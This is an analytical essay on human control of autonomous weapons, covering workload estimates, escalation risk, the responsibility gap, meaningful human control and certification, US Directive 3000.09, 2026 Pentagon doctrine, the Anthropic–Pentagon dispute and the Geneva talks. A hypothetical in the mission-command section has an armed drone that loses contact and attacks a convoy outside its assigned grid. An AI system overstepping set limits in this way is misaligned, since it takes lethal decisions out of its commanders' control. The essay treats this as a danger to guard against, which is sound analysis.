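The number of drones one person can manage depends on the task and the screen. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people short clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones and asked them to report the colour of one that vanished. Small changes in group size had little effect on accuracy, but people made more mistakes when the group suddenly grew by eight or more. The task was artificial, and a computer could easily have noticed the missing drone. Still, sudden increases seem likely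 in a battle, where an operator might have to take over a wounded colleague's drones.

The number of people needed to approve attacks depends on how often the drones find something. If n drones each report a possible target every T seconds, and an operator needs t seconds to check one, the checks will fully occupy

n × t / T operators.

If 100 drones each report something every ten minutes and each check takes 30 seconds, the checks would keep five operators busy. In practice the army would need more, because people need breaks and reports may arrive together. Software that raised fewer false alarms could reduce the work. On the road where 49 of the 68 flagged vehicles were civilian, a program that avoided those 49 mistakes would cut the number of checks by 72 per cent.

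Large numbers of drones are therefore a good reason to let software fly and coordinate them. They are a weaker reason to let it choose whom to attack, since an army can add people to check targets without adding a pilot for every drone. But the army may not have enough people to do this, and they would need working communication links to the drones.

### Limits on area and time

When nobody can approve an attack during the flight, a person can still approve the mission and limit where and how long the weapon searches. Scharre's 2016 CNAS report *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* compares two weapons that home in on enemy radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, so its crew have to launch it at a known or likely radar and can consider whether that radar is in a city. The Israeli Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so its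 crew can only judge in general whether attacking radars in that area is acceptable.

The difference matters even if both weapons use the same recognition software, because the Harpy has far more opportunities to find the wrong thing. For a drone that searches for vehicles, the expected number of false matches is

f × d × w × s × T,

where f is the share of civilian vehicles that the software mistakes for military ones, d the number of civilian vehicles per square kilometre, w the width of the strip the drone can see, s its speed and T its search time.

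Suppose there is one civilian vehicle per square kilometre, and the drone scans a strip half a kilometre wide, flies 1.5 kilometres a minute and misidentifies 5 per cent of civilian vehicles as targets. A three-minute search covers 2.25 square kilometres and produces about 0.1 false matches on average. A half-hour search produces about 1.1, but commanders have a reason to search for longer because they would also find ten times as many military vehicles.

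A time limit also helps because the officer's information gets old. If she sees an empty road at noon and launches at once, her judgement will probably still be sound three minutes later, but by half past twelve a bus may have arrived.

### When both sides automate

An automatic system that only shoots down incoming missiles gives an enemy little reason to escalate. The risk of escalation is greater if the system may also attack whoever fired, as Project Alpha's robot was meant to do. Suppose two hostile ships face each other in a crisis, each with software that returns fire within ten seconds. If a commander needs two minutes to learn what has happened and order a halt, the ships could exchange a dozen attacks before the order takes effect, even if the first shot was a mistake.

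Scharre warned that a government might send fully autonomous drones to patrol a disputed area because they react quickly and put no crew at risk. A drone could then attack a target that would be legitimate in war when its commander wanted to avoid war. He also pointed out that thousands of identical drones could all make the same mistake at once, which is very unlikely with thousands of soldiers.

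Financial markets have had a similar problem. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down sharply within minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, but two hostile navies have no equivalent institution that can pause them both.

Uncrewed weapons might also make a crisis less dangerous. CIMSEC, a forum on maritime security, describes an emerging view that losing a drone gives a government less reason to retaliate than losing a pilot. In 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, and the United States did not respond with a military strike. But people made that choice, so the case supports removing crews from aircraft more than removing people from the decision to fire. The forum doubts that the pattern would hold in the Indo-Pacific, where countries will compete with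 uncrewed ships and submarines as well as aircraft.

There is no well-documented case of two automatic weapon systems drawing their countries into a wider fight, so the size of this risk is uncertain. A navy could reduce it by letting the Phalanx fire automatically at incoming missiles but requiring a person's approval for any attack on the ship or aircraft that launched them. The delay might allow the enemy to fire again, but the ship's automatic defences would still be working while the captain decided.

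## Whether a machine may decide to kill, and who answers for it

Suppose engineers solved all these practical problems, so that the radio link held, nobody had to hurry, and trials showed that a drone's software distinguished soldiers from civilians better than any officer. Some people would still insist that a person decide whether to kill. Their reasons would have to outweigh the lives the software would save.

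### Why a better machine might not be enough

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012), a philosopher of technology, separates the empirical question of whether a machine could make life-and-death decisions well enough from the moral question of whether it should make them at all. Arkin's comparison of robots with soldiers addresses the first question. Asaro argues that a machine should not make these decisions, however well it performs.

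Asaro's argument begins with how much interpretation the law of war requires. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in fighting. Under the ICRC's guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to do enough harm, causes that harm directly and aims to support one side against the other. A farmer who shoots at soldiers looting his barn may still be a protected civilian, because he is defending himself against a crime. Deciding whether he is protected requires working out what he is doing and why. Asaro thinks the law requires combatants to do this reasoning, not merely to reach the right answer.

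Asaro compares killing in war with a trial. Defendants have a right to question the rules and how a court applies them, and he thinks only people can properly consider such a challenge. He would reject a computer as a judge even if it made fewer mistakes than human judges. He concludes that people have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has judged the force legitimate "in each and every case".

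But an enemy soldier gets no hearing, and the law generally allows the other side to kill him because he is a soldier, whatever he has personally done. Asaro's standard is also hard to apply to older weapons such as artillery, because gunners do not consider their victims one by one.

In 2009 Asaro founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with Robert Sparrow, the roboticist Noel Sharkey and the physicist Jürgen Altmann. The committee says in its mission statement that "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". Sharkey has argued mainly that machines lack the judgement that distinction and proportionality require. His case is partly about capability, so some of it would no longer hold if machines improved.

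Objections based on dignity apply even if the machine makes no mistakes. Human Rights Watch argues that a machine would kill without being able to understand the value of a human life, and would reduce its targets to data points. A 2018 ICRC paper on the ethics of these weapons similarly held that it matters how people are killed, not only whether they are. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on the ICRC's law blog, quotes Christof Heyns, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, who called the use of force by unmanned systems in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity". His case is easier to make for policing than for war, because police may normally kill only to stop a serious threat, so they must judge the particular person in front of them.

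Bombing people from 30,000 feet does not treat them as individuals either. Amanda Sharkey (2018) similarly notes that other weapons compromise dignity too and that the concept of dignity is ambiguous. She advises opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on the dignity argument alone.

People can also refuse to kill. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* lists the fear that war will become crueller if armies delegate it to machines incapable of empathy. Arkin's governor would spare the man at the stream only if somebody had included a rule for mercy in its orders. Refusal can matter far beyond one life, as in August 1991, when members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building and the coup they were supposed to support collapsed. Two years earlier, in Beijing, most of the troops sent against protesters had obeyed. Human refusal is therefore unreliable, but a government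 with armed machines would need far fewer people to agree to an order. A program like the ethical governor might block a massacre, unless whoever controlled the software removed the rule against it from every machine at once.

### Would the victims care who decided?

Suppose soldiers searching a town would mistakenly kill ten civilians and machines would kill four. The townspeople, not knowing who would die, would probably choose the machines. Anyone who sends the soldiers has to explain why six more people should die so that a human can make the decision. Their families would take little comfort in knowing that a person made each decision, especially if he was frightened and had only half a second to think.

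*Crimes of dispassion* offers a reply to comparisons of this kind, arguing that moral cases for autonomous weapons often rest on overly idealised accounts. It claims that these weapons dehumanise both their users and their targets, because killing becomes authorised and routine and moral restraint wears away. If so, commanders might order enough extra searches to cancel out the machines' advantage.

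That is a prediction about how people would behave, and evidence could disprove it. If the number of operations stayed the same and the machines reliably killed fewer civilians, dignity alone would be a weak reason to send soldiers instead. People's capacity to refuse orders is a stronger reason to keep them involved, because a machine that carries out a terrible order exactly as designed has no error for engineers to correct.

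### What people in nine countries think

Many members of the public agree with Asaro's principle in general terms but are less consistent about particular weapons. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an online survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, which the polling company Ipsos conducted between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses differed in whether they involved lethal force and how much they left to the machine. Respondents also rated, from 1 to 7, their agreement that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control.

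The table gives the average answers for three of the uses and for that principle:

| Country | AI finds supply routes in satellite pictures | AI identifies possible targets for air strikes | AI defence system destroys enemy units without human intervention | Machines should never decide about life and death without human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
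| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The autonomous defence system was the least popular of the six uses in every country. Its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain, even though people in every country agreed strongly with a principle that seems to forbid such a system. The wording may partly explain why the ratings were not lower, since the question described a defensive system that destroys "enemy units" and respondents did not have to imagine it hitting civilians.

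The averages may also overstate public support, because people who opposed lethal autonomy in principle were more likely to give no rating. In France, 28.5 per cent of respondents said they could not assess the military uses, compared with 6.6 per cent in China. The survey reached only internet users and did not include Ukraine, Russia or Israel.

Respondents' views on how much AI benefits society predicted their opinion of the autonomous system about four times as strongly as their principled opposition to such weapons did. Some may have been judging AI in general more than the decision to kill. The survey can help a government learn what voters will tolerate, but public support for a weapon doesn't make it right to use.

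### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Asaro's principle would keep a person in the decision for the sake of the people a weapon might kill. Another reason is to have someone who can answer for a wrongful death. Sparrow gave the best-known version of this argument in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered, and asked whom a court should try. His argument has five steps:

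1. An army may fight only in ways that leave someone who can fairly answer for wrongful killings.
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer for the bombing if they warned the army about the weapon's limits, or if it learned to act in ways they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander cannot fairly answer for it, because the order to launch did not determine whom the weapon would bomb.
4. The machine cannot answer for it, because nobody can meaningfully punish a thing that cannot suffer.
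5. No one else is left, so armies should not use such weapons.

Sparrow defends the first step of the argument by saying that respect for the people an army kills, even enemies, requires at least that somebody take responsibility for their deaths. Officers who expect to be held responsible for a massacre also have a reason to prevent one.

The argument about programmers is persuasive only for some weapons. Engineers who hid test results showing that the aircraft ignored white flags would plainly be to blame, but if they disclosed the problem, much of the blame would shift to whoever bought or launched it.

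The claim that the machine cannot be held responsible holds for a weapon sophisticated enough to surprise its commander but not to be a moral agent. Sparrow compared such weapons with child soldiers, who can act on their own without being fully responsible for what they do. His later paper *Robots and respect* notes that a machine with autonomy in the strongest sense would be responsible for its own actions, so it could in principle answer for a crime.

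Most critics dispute the step about the commander. According to Reason's *Killer Robots*, the legal scholars Hollis and Margulies think states and commanders can be held accountable for autonomous weapons much as they are for the forces they command. An officer can be at fault without having chosen the victim. Suppose she knows that a drone's software mistakes 1 in 20 civilian vehicles for military ones, and she releases the drone over a busy road. If it hits a school bus, a court can find her reckless without knowing why the software targeted that bus.

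Suppose instead that careful tests found 1 mistake in 10,000, the road was nearly empty, and the drone still hit the bus. The officer took a reasonable risk, and it would be unfair to treat her as a murderer. Sparrow's gap remains, but it looks much like the gap left by a shell with a faulty fuse, and armies have always caused some deaths for which nobody deserves punishment.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, go further and argue that a chain of responsibility always exists, because people make a series of decisions before any weapon reaches the battlefield. Those decisions show that people contributed to the death, but not that any of them contributed enough to deserve serious blame.

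Blame can be spread across many people even when humans make every decision, as in an accident that Cummings describes in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones over northern Iraq and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. A controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but a colleague on the same aircraft who was talking to the fighter pilots did not know this. One investigation found 130 human errors. Only one officer, from the radar aircraft, faced a court martial, and it acquitted him.

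Responsibility gaps also arise without machines, but autonomous weapons could make them more common by adding programmers, data suppliers and software updates to the possible causes of a wrongful death. A government can pay compensation without proving that any individual committed a crime, but this gives officers less reason to be careful than the prospect of a trial does.

### The moral crumple zone

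An army could seem to close the gap by putting an operator at a screen and holding that person responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this kind of position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

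One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447. The pilots made serious mistakes, but they had little practice flying by hand at high altitude because automation normally flew the plane there. Blaming only the pilots would leave the design of the system unexamined. Elish's main cases are civilian accidents, so they are better evidence of how blame shifts after a failure than of what a war crimes court would do.

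Asaro describes a military version in which a poorly trained person must quickly verify targets as they appear on a screen and press a button to authorise each attack. He thinks such a person "may be no better than an automaton", and that designing a system this way is itself irresponsible. Automation bias makes the problem worse, because an operator who accepts the software's advice will appear in the records as the person who approved the strike.

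If the Israeli officers' account of Lavender is accurate, an officer who spent 20 seconds confirming that a target was male could reasonably answer for doing that check badly. It would be much less fair to make him answer for the evidence used to select the target, which he never saw, while excusing the commander who decided that 20 seconds was enough.

### Two tests of meaningful human control

Campaigners and philosophers have called for *meaningful human control* so that a person's part in an attack is more than a formality. This means that people must have enough understanding, time and power over a weapon's use of force to be responsible for it. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* says that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots appeared to shift its emphasis from a ban to this demand. It adds that the shift was smaller than it looked, because some moral arguments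 for a ban also support very strict versions of control.

Hepworth and colleagues list four elements that existing definitions share. Operators need training and clear information. They also need a way to intervene and enough time to use it. The weapon has to be predictable and reliable. An accountability system has to cover the weapon from design to retirement.

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two more general conditions. The *tracking* condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and recognise that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects.

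An officer might launch a missile into a grid to find and destroy tanks. She wants to stop an armoured attack, and the missile responds to that reason by searching for tanks. She also wants to spare civilians and surrendering soldiers, but the missile does not respond to a white flag or to a family sheltering beside a tank, so it fails the tracking condition in a town. It might pass in an empty desert where only enemy armour is moving, if the search lasts only a few minutes, because the situations it cannot recognise are unlikely to arise.

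Whether the missile meets the tracing condition depends on what the officer and the people around her understand about it. If she knows which vehicles it confuses with tanks and what it does when it finds none, she can fairly answer for launching it. If a salesman told her only that it "hits tanks" and nobody else in the chain understands it any better, the missile doesn't meet the condition, even if it hits only tanks.

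Improving a weapon can make one condition easier to meet and the other harder. Engineers might retrain the missile to recognise white flags, which would make it respond to more of the officer's reasons. But if the new software behaves in ways nobody understands, tracing becomes harder.

The conditions also differ from the usual test of whether a human is in the loop. An officer who approves a strike after an AI agent has left out crucial pictures is in the loop, but may not understand what she is approving. The officer with the missile in the desert cannot stop it after launch, but she may understand exactly what it will do. Asaro would still object to the missile because nobody considers the particular crew it kills.

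### Certifying the weapon, or commanding it

Cummings thinks people often cannot exercise the control demanded of them during an attack. A pilot bombing a building has to fly the aircraft, watch for missiles and check for civilians, all under severe stress. She adds that if meaningful control only requires a person to launch the weapon, that person may be 4,000 miles from the target.

*Lethal Autonomous Weapons* proposes *meaningful human certification*, which has two layers. First, a senior person certifies that a target is legitimate and specifies the conditions under which forces may attack it. Second, the weapon must have passed rigorous tests showing that it identifies targets, reacts to unexpected events and follows the rules better than people do in similar circumstances. The tests would also have to cover hacking.

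Cummings considers the Tomahawk, a long-range cruise missile, good enough by this standard for buildings and other fixed, well-mapped targets. She wrote in 2019 that computer vision was far too unreliable for moving targets in a changing scene. But if a weapon proved superior, she thinks armed forces would be obliged to use it. Such a weapon might, for example, detect a child in the last seconds and steer away, whereas a person would have approved the strike too early to take the child into account.

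Certification would not prevent every disaster. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The bombs hit the coordinates they were given, but the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates for the intended target, a Yugoslav warehouse about 500 yards away. Cummings argues that accountability is at least clear in such cases, and the CIA later dismissed one officer and reprimanded several others.

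She would also end the legal protection that American weapon makers have against claims for battlefield accidents, so that companies share the burden of proving their weapons safe. This would give them a strong reason to test thoroughly but not a method for doing it, and Cummings admits that engineers cannot yet predict when a vision program will misidentify something. A certificate would also have to specify places and conditions, because software that is safe in a desert may be dangerous on a busy road.

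Hepworth and colleagues propose an alternative, *meaningful human command*, which puts more weight on the order a commander gives. They borrow from *mission command*, a military philosophy in which a commander explains the purpose and limits of a mission and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. They argue that constant human control defeats the purpose of autonomy and needs radio links that an enemy can attack.

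Their example is an invented casualty evacuation. A commander orders an uncrewed vehicle to carry an unconscious soldier to hospital, to put concealment before speed, and to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the way, and the only suitable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to contact the commander, but its message does not get through, so it takes the detour. The commander approves the detour when contact returns.

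This is sensible behaviour for an ambulance, since waiting might kill the patient, but it would be alarming in a weapon. Suppose a commander tells an armed drone to search one grid and ask before leaving it. The drone loses its link, detects a convoy just outside the grid, and attacks because destroying convoys fits the mission's purpose. If the convoy turns out to be carrying refugees, the commander's disapproval comes too late. A command model for weapons would need some limits that the machine may never relax, even when a wider search would serve the commander's purpose.

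Mission command also relies on subordinates who can be punished for exceeding their orders. Hepworth and colleagues accept that a machine cannot take part in mutual trust, and they keep people accountable. But the commander could then become a moral crumple zone, blamed for software that misinterpreted the order. Certification would reduce that danger. The vehicle in their example had been tested and certified months before the mission, so the two proposals can work together.

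### Four points at which a person can decide

A person can make a decision about a killing at four points, the earliest of which may come years before it:

| Point of decision | Who decides | What they can know | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | Officials, using engineers' tests | How often the weapon made mistakes in trials | Where and against whom an army will use it |
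| Rules of engagement | Senior commanders and lawyers | The aims of the operation and the kinds of target it allows | Who will be on a particular road |
| Launch | The officer who releases the weapon | The area, the time and the latest pictures | Which vehicle the weapon will find |
| Individual attack | The operator who approves or stops it | The vehicle and the people visible around it | How the software chose it and what evidence it discarded |

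People who decide early have time to think but know little about the eventual victims. An operator who decides last may see the victims, but has the least time and often knows little about the software. Asaro's principle requires a judgement at this last point, at least when the target is a person. Cummings gives most importance to certifying the weapon and approving targets in advance, and Hepworth and colleagues to the order that starts the mission.

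Suppose a drone hits a school bus. The officials who certified it are to blame if they ignored tests in which it mistook buses for troop carriers. The commanders who wrote the rules are to blame if they allowed it to hunt on civilian roads without good reason. The officer who launched it is to blame if she knew that children would be travelling at that hour, and the operator if he could see the bus and had time to stop the attack. An investigator can establish this only if the army has recorded what each of them knew and decided. If all of them were careful, it would be wrong to pick one to punish, but the government that sent the drone would still owe the families an explanation and compensation.

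## Who controls lethal decisions under current rules

Most governments with a published position on autonomous weapons want people to make decisions when a weapon is certified, when the rules of engagement are written, or when the weapon is launched. Few require a person to approve each attack, although officials sometimes speak as if they did. The United States has published more detail than most, and its policy requires human judgement while still allowing the military to field weapons that choose their own targets.

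### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense issued its first policy on autonomous weapons in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is usually called Directive 3000.09. Its central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

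This rule does not require a human in the loop, because a commander can exercise judgement by deciding to launch a weapon. The rest of the directive supports this reading, since it explains how officials can approve autonomous weapons. If an operator had to approve every attack, officials would have no autonomous weapons to approve.

A Defense Department official nevertheless said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The 2023 text contains no such statement. The official may have meant only that a person always decides to use the weapon, a standard that landmines also meet.

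The Pentagon has not specified which level of judgement is appropriate. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group, criticised both editions of the directive for leaving the phrase unexplained. The American government defended the vagueness in a 2018 paper, arguing that the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. That is reasonable, since a rule strict enough for a drone over a town would prevent a ship from using its automatic guns. But an officer cannot tell from the directive when the level of judgement is too low.

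The directive requires a weapon to finish its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else break off or ask an operator. The people who authorise or operate the weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

### How officials approve a weapon

A drone that waits for an operator to approve each attack goes through only the ordinary process for buying weapons. If it attacks after a countdown, or if nobody can recall it, three senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

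Before development, the officials check that the design leaves room for human judgement and accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target. Before fielding, they check that engineers have tested the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy's countermeasures, and can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Lawyers review it at both stages. If the software, targets or surroundings later change substantially, the weapon needs a new review. For example, a drone approved for attacking tanks in a desert would presumably need one before it could be used against trucks in a suburb.

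This resembles the certification that Cummings proposes, but the directive doesn't require a weapon to perform better than a person. It requires the risk of unintended attacks to be "acceptable", which under its terms does not mean minimising risk by never engaging targets. It doesn't forbid any kind of autonomous weapon outright.

Some autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. They include supervised systems, such as the Phalanx, that defend staffed bases and crewed ships and vehicles against very fast or numerous attacks, provided they target equipment and not people. In 2023 the Pentagon extended this exemption to systems that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The extension is harder to justify, because the best reason for letting a ship fire automatically is that its crew may die if it waits.

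Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, published by the department's own news service, that the core of the directive had not changed. The rule on human judgement stayed the same, but the update dropped a provision about jamming. That provision, in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required engineers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle would not start choosing new targets if it lost communications.

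The 2023 edition has no equivalent sentence. Under it, a semi-autonomous weapon can skip the senior review only if it has no autonomous mode, so a drone designed to choose targets when jammed would still need approval. The old provision was also one of the conditions for skipping the review, and officials might have approved an exception even then. Still, it set a design requirement, which the new edition mostly replaces with a requirement to seek approval.

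The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The directive's 2012 edition exempted the legal review from such waivers. The new waiver clause omits that exemption, although another part of the directive still requires legal reviews. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver to it. The public learns much less. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, so outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers have ever refused a weapon, or how often.

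### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The directive governs weapons, while the Pentagon's targeting doctrine describes how commanders choose what to attack. A new chapter in an unpublished April 2026 revision of the doctrine suggests that faster wars and enemies' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

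The chapter foresees AI initiating actions while people only monitor them. The operator of the drone over the road would then move from "in the loop" to "on the loop" and could permit an attack by doing nothing.

The chapter is a forecast and does not authorise any particular weapon. The doctrine also states that forces should not rely too heavily on AI without human oversight, and it makes commanders responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area. It says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and that clear ethical guidelines are needed, but it does not provide them.

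A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies do not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the doctrine if the official was describing the present and the doctrine describes the future. Even then, the claim needs qualification, because a Phalanx in automatic mode selects and strikes targets by itself. Either the official did not count the Phalanx as AI, or its shots did not count as critical decisions. The official did not say who decides which decisions are critical.

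A human in the loop also cannot guarantee a sound decision. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, an American strike hit a school beside a naval base in the city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The school was on record as a military facility because of outdated data, according to NOTUS. If people approved every target, as the Pentagon's statement implies, their approval did not prevent the strike. The mistake seems to have occurred well before the final decision, when someone compiled the record or failed to update it.

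### The update ordered in June 2026

In June, President Donald Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 by 3 September, but by early December there was no public sign of a new edition. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the update without publicity. A 2023 law requires the defence secretary to report and explain any change to the directive to the defence committees in Congress within 30 days, but the public might not see that report.

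The changes in the update are therefore unknown, although the White House memorandum gives some idea of their direction. It calls for AI that respects the chain of command and is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action as needed. A person on the loop could do that without approving any attacks. The memorandum criticises America's competitors for neglecting human oversight, but does not require human judgement over the use of force. It also orders annual reviews of the directive, so the rules may change more often than in the past.

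Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and former Marine, objected to the short deadline in a letter to Hegseth. He feared that weaker safeguards would lead to attacks on American troops, allies and civilians. According to DefenseScoop, he also warned that a host country might restrict American bases or flights after such an accident, which would give an enemy a reason to cause one by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon.

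Michael Horowitz, whose experiments tested how people respond to AI advice, worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official. He told NOTUS that he was less worried about the update because he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. But he wanted Congress to codify the central role of humans in decisions about force.

The Senate's defence bill for 2027 would partly achieve that. It would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", and require reports to Congress on incidents involving autonomous weapons. A defence secretary could not remove the phrase from a law as easily as from a directive, but the bill does not define the phrase either. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reported in mid-November that the House had passed its own version and the Senate had not yet voted. Both versions expire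 if Congress does not pass a final bill before 3 January 2027.

### Whether developers follow the rules

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a review of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. They included tools that identify targets, process surveillance and help with tactical decisions. The auditors asked officials on each project about six principles for responsible AI that the Pentagon set out in 2021, including real-time monitoring.

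Most of the ten projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). But four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system in use. The office that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its ten approved posts.

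Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage. The principles come from a memo, which carries less weight than a directive. The answers about monitoring still matter for weapons, because the directive's final review requires a plan to detect changes in the surroundings or data that could make a weapon fail. Without monitoring, people may not notice when a drone certified on one front starts mistaking vans for military trucks on another.

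### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new command that would supply drones and other autonomous systems to all the American services. A four-star officer would lead it, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Two weeks later, Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service would also set up its own component command.

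In December the command was still mostly a plan. According to a 30 November memo reported by Vincent, the Pentagon would propose a commander to Trump by 7 January 2027 and have the command ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027. A full combatant command needs authority from Congress. The Senate's defence bill would create a similar Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, but Greenberg Traurig lists this among the unresolved differences with the House. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

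None of these plans determines who approves an attack. The command would mainly affect certification, by influencing which weapons the armed forces buy and how quickly. The 2023 directive makes the military departments, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command responsible for testing weapons and submitting them for review. If the new command developed weapons itself, the Pentagon would need to clarify who was responsible for these steps. A headquarters whose mission is to build drones quickly has a reason to consider the reviews too slow, which is a good argument for keeping the reviewers outside it.

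### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about whether a supplier may also set limits. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a public statement that the company would not provide its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but argued that today's leading AI systems were not reliable enough to power them and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He offered to work with the Pentagon on improving the systems. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the company also insisted that humans should make the final decision to use force. Amodei's argument is close to Cummings's, and better machines would weaken it but not Asaro's.

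The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it wanted to use Anthropic's model for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. Both sides said they wanted people involved, but they disagreed about whether a contract should guarantee it.

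The Pentagon had a reasonable concern, because a commander cannot plan around software that its maker might withhold during a war. Governments, unlike companies, also answer to voters for how they fight. But a promise to use AI lawfully protects human judgement only as far as the law does, and Directive 3000.09 permits weapons that attack without anyone's approval. OpenAI, which made its own agreement with the Pentagon that month, published a clause with the same weakness. It bars the company's AI from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

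The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, and the company sued in March. In early rulings, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, while an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. The cases concerned the government's treatment of a supplier, so the courts did not have to decide whether a chatbot was reliable enough to control a weapon.

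The June memorandum favored the Pentagon's position. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, prevent its use or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, as far as the law permits, with exceptions of up to a year. A company can still refuse to sell its software, but once it sells, it would find it much harder to control how the military uses it.

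Anthropic's condition that a human must make the final decision would not have prevented its software from playing a large part in choosing targets. NOTUS reported that Claude helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many officers could have shared the work and taken much longer over each target, but the condition sets no minimum time for the decision.

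### The talks in Geneva

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments discuss them mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. In 2019 the members endorsed guiding principles under which people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. In 2025 the chair of the convention's expert group circulated draft text that went further and called for human judgement and control appropriate to the context. Both the principles and the draft leave open whether a person must approve each attack.

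The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. An expert group has two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons, and will recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews. The UN secretary-general had wanted governments to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

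The ICRC regretted that the conference had not ordered immediate treaty negotiations, which 163 states had urged in a UN committee the month before. It wants governments to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Under such a treaty, a person would have to choose every human target, but a ship's guns could still fire automatically at missiles.

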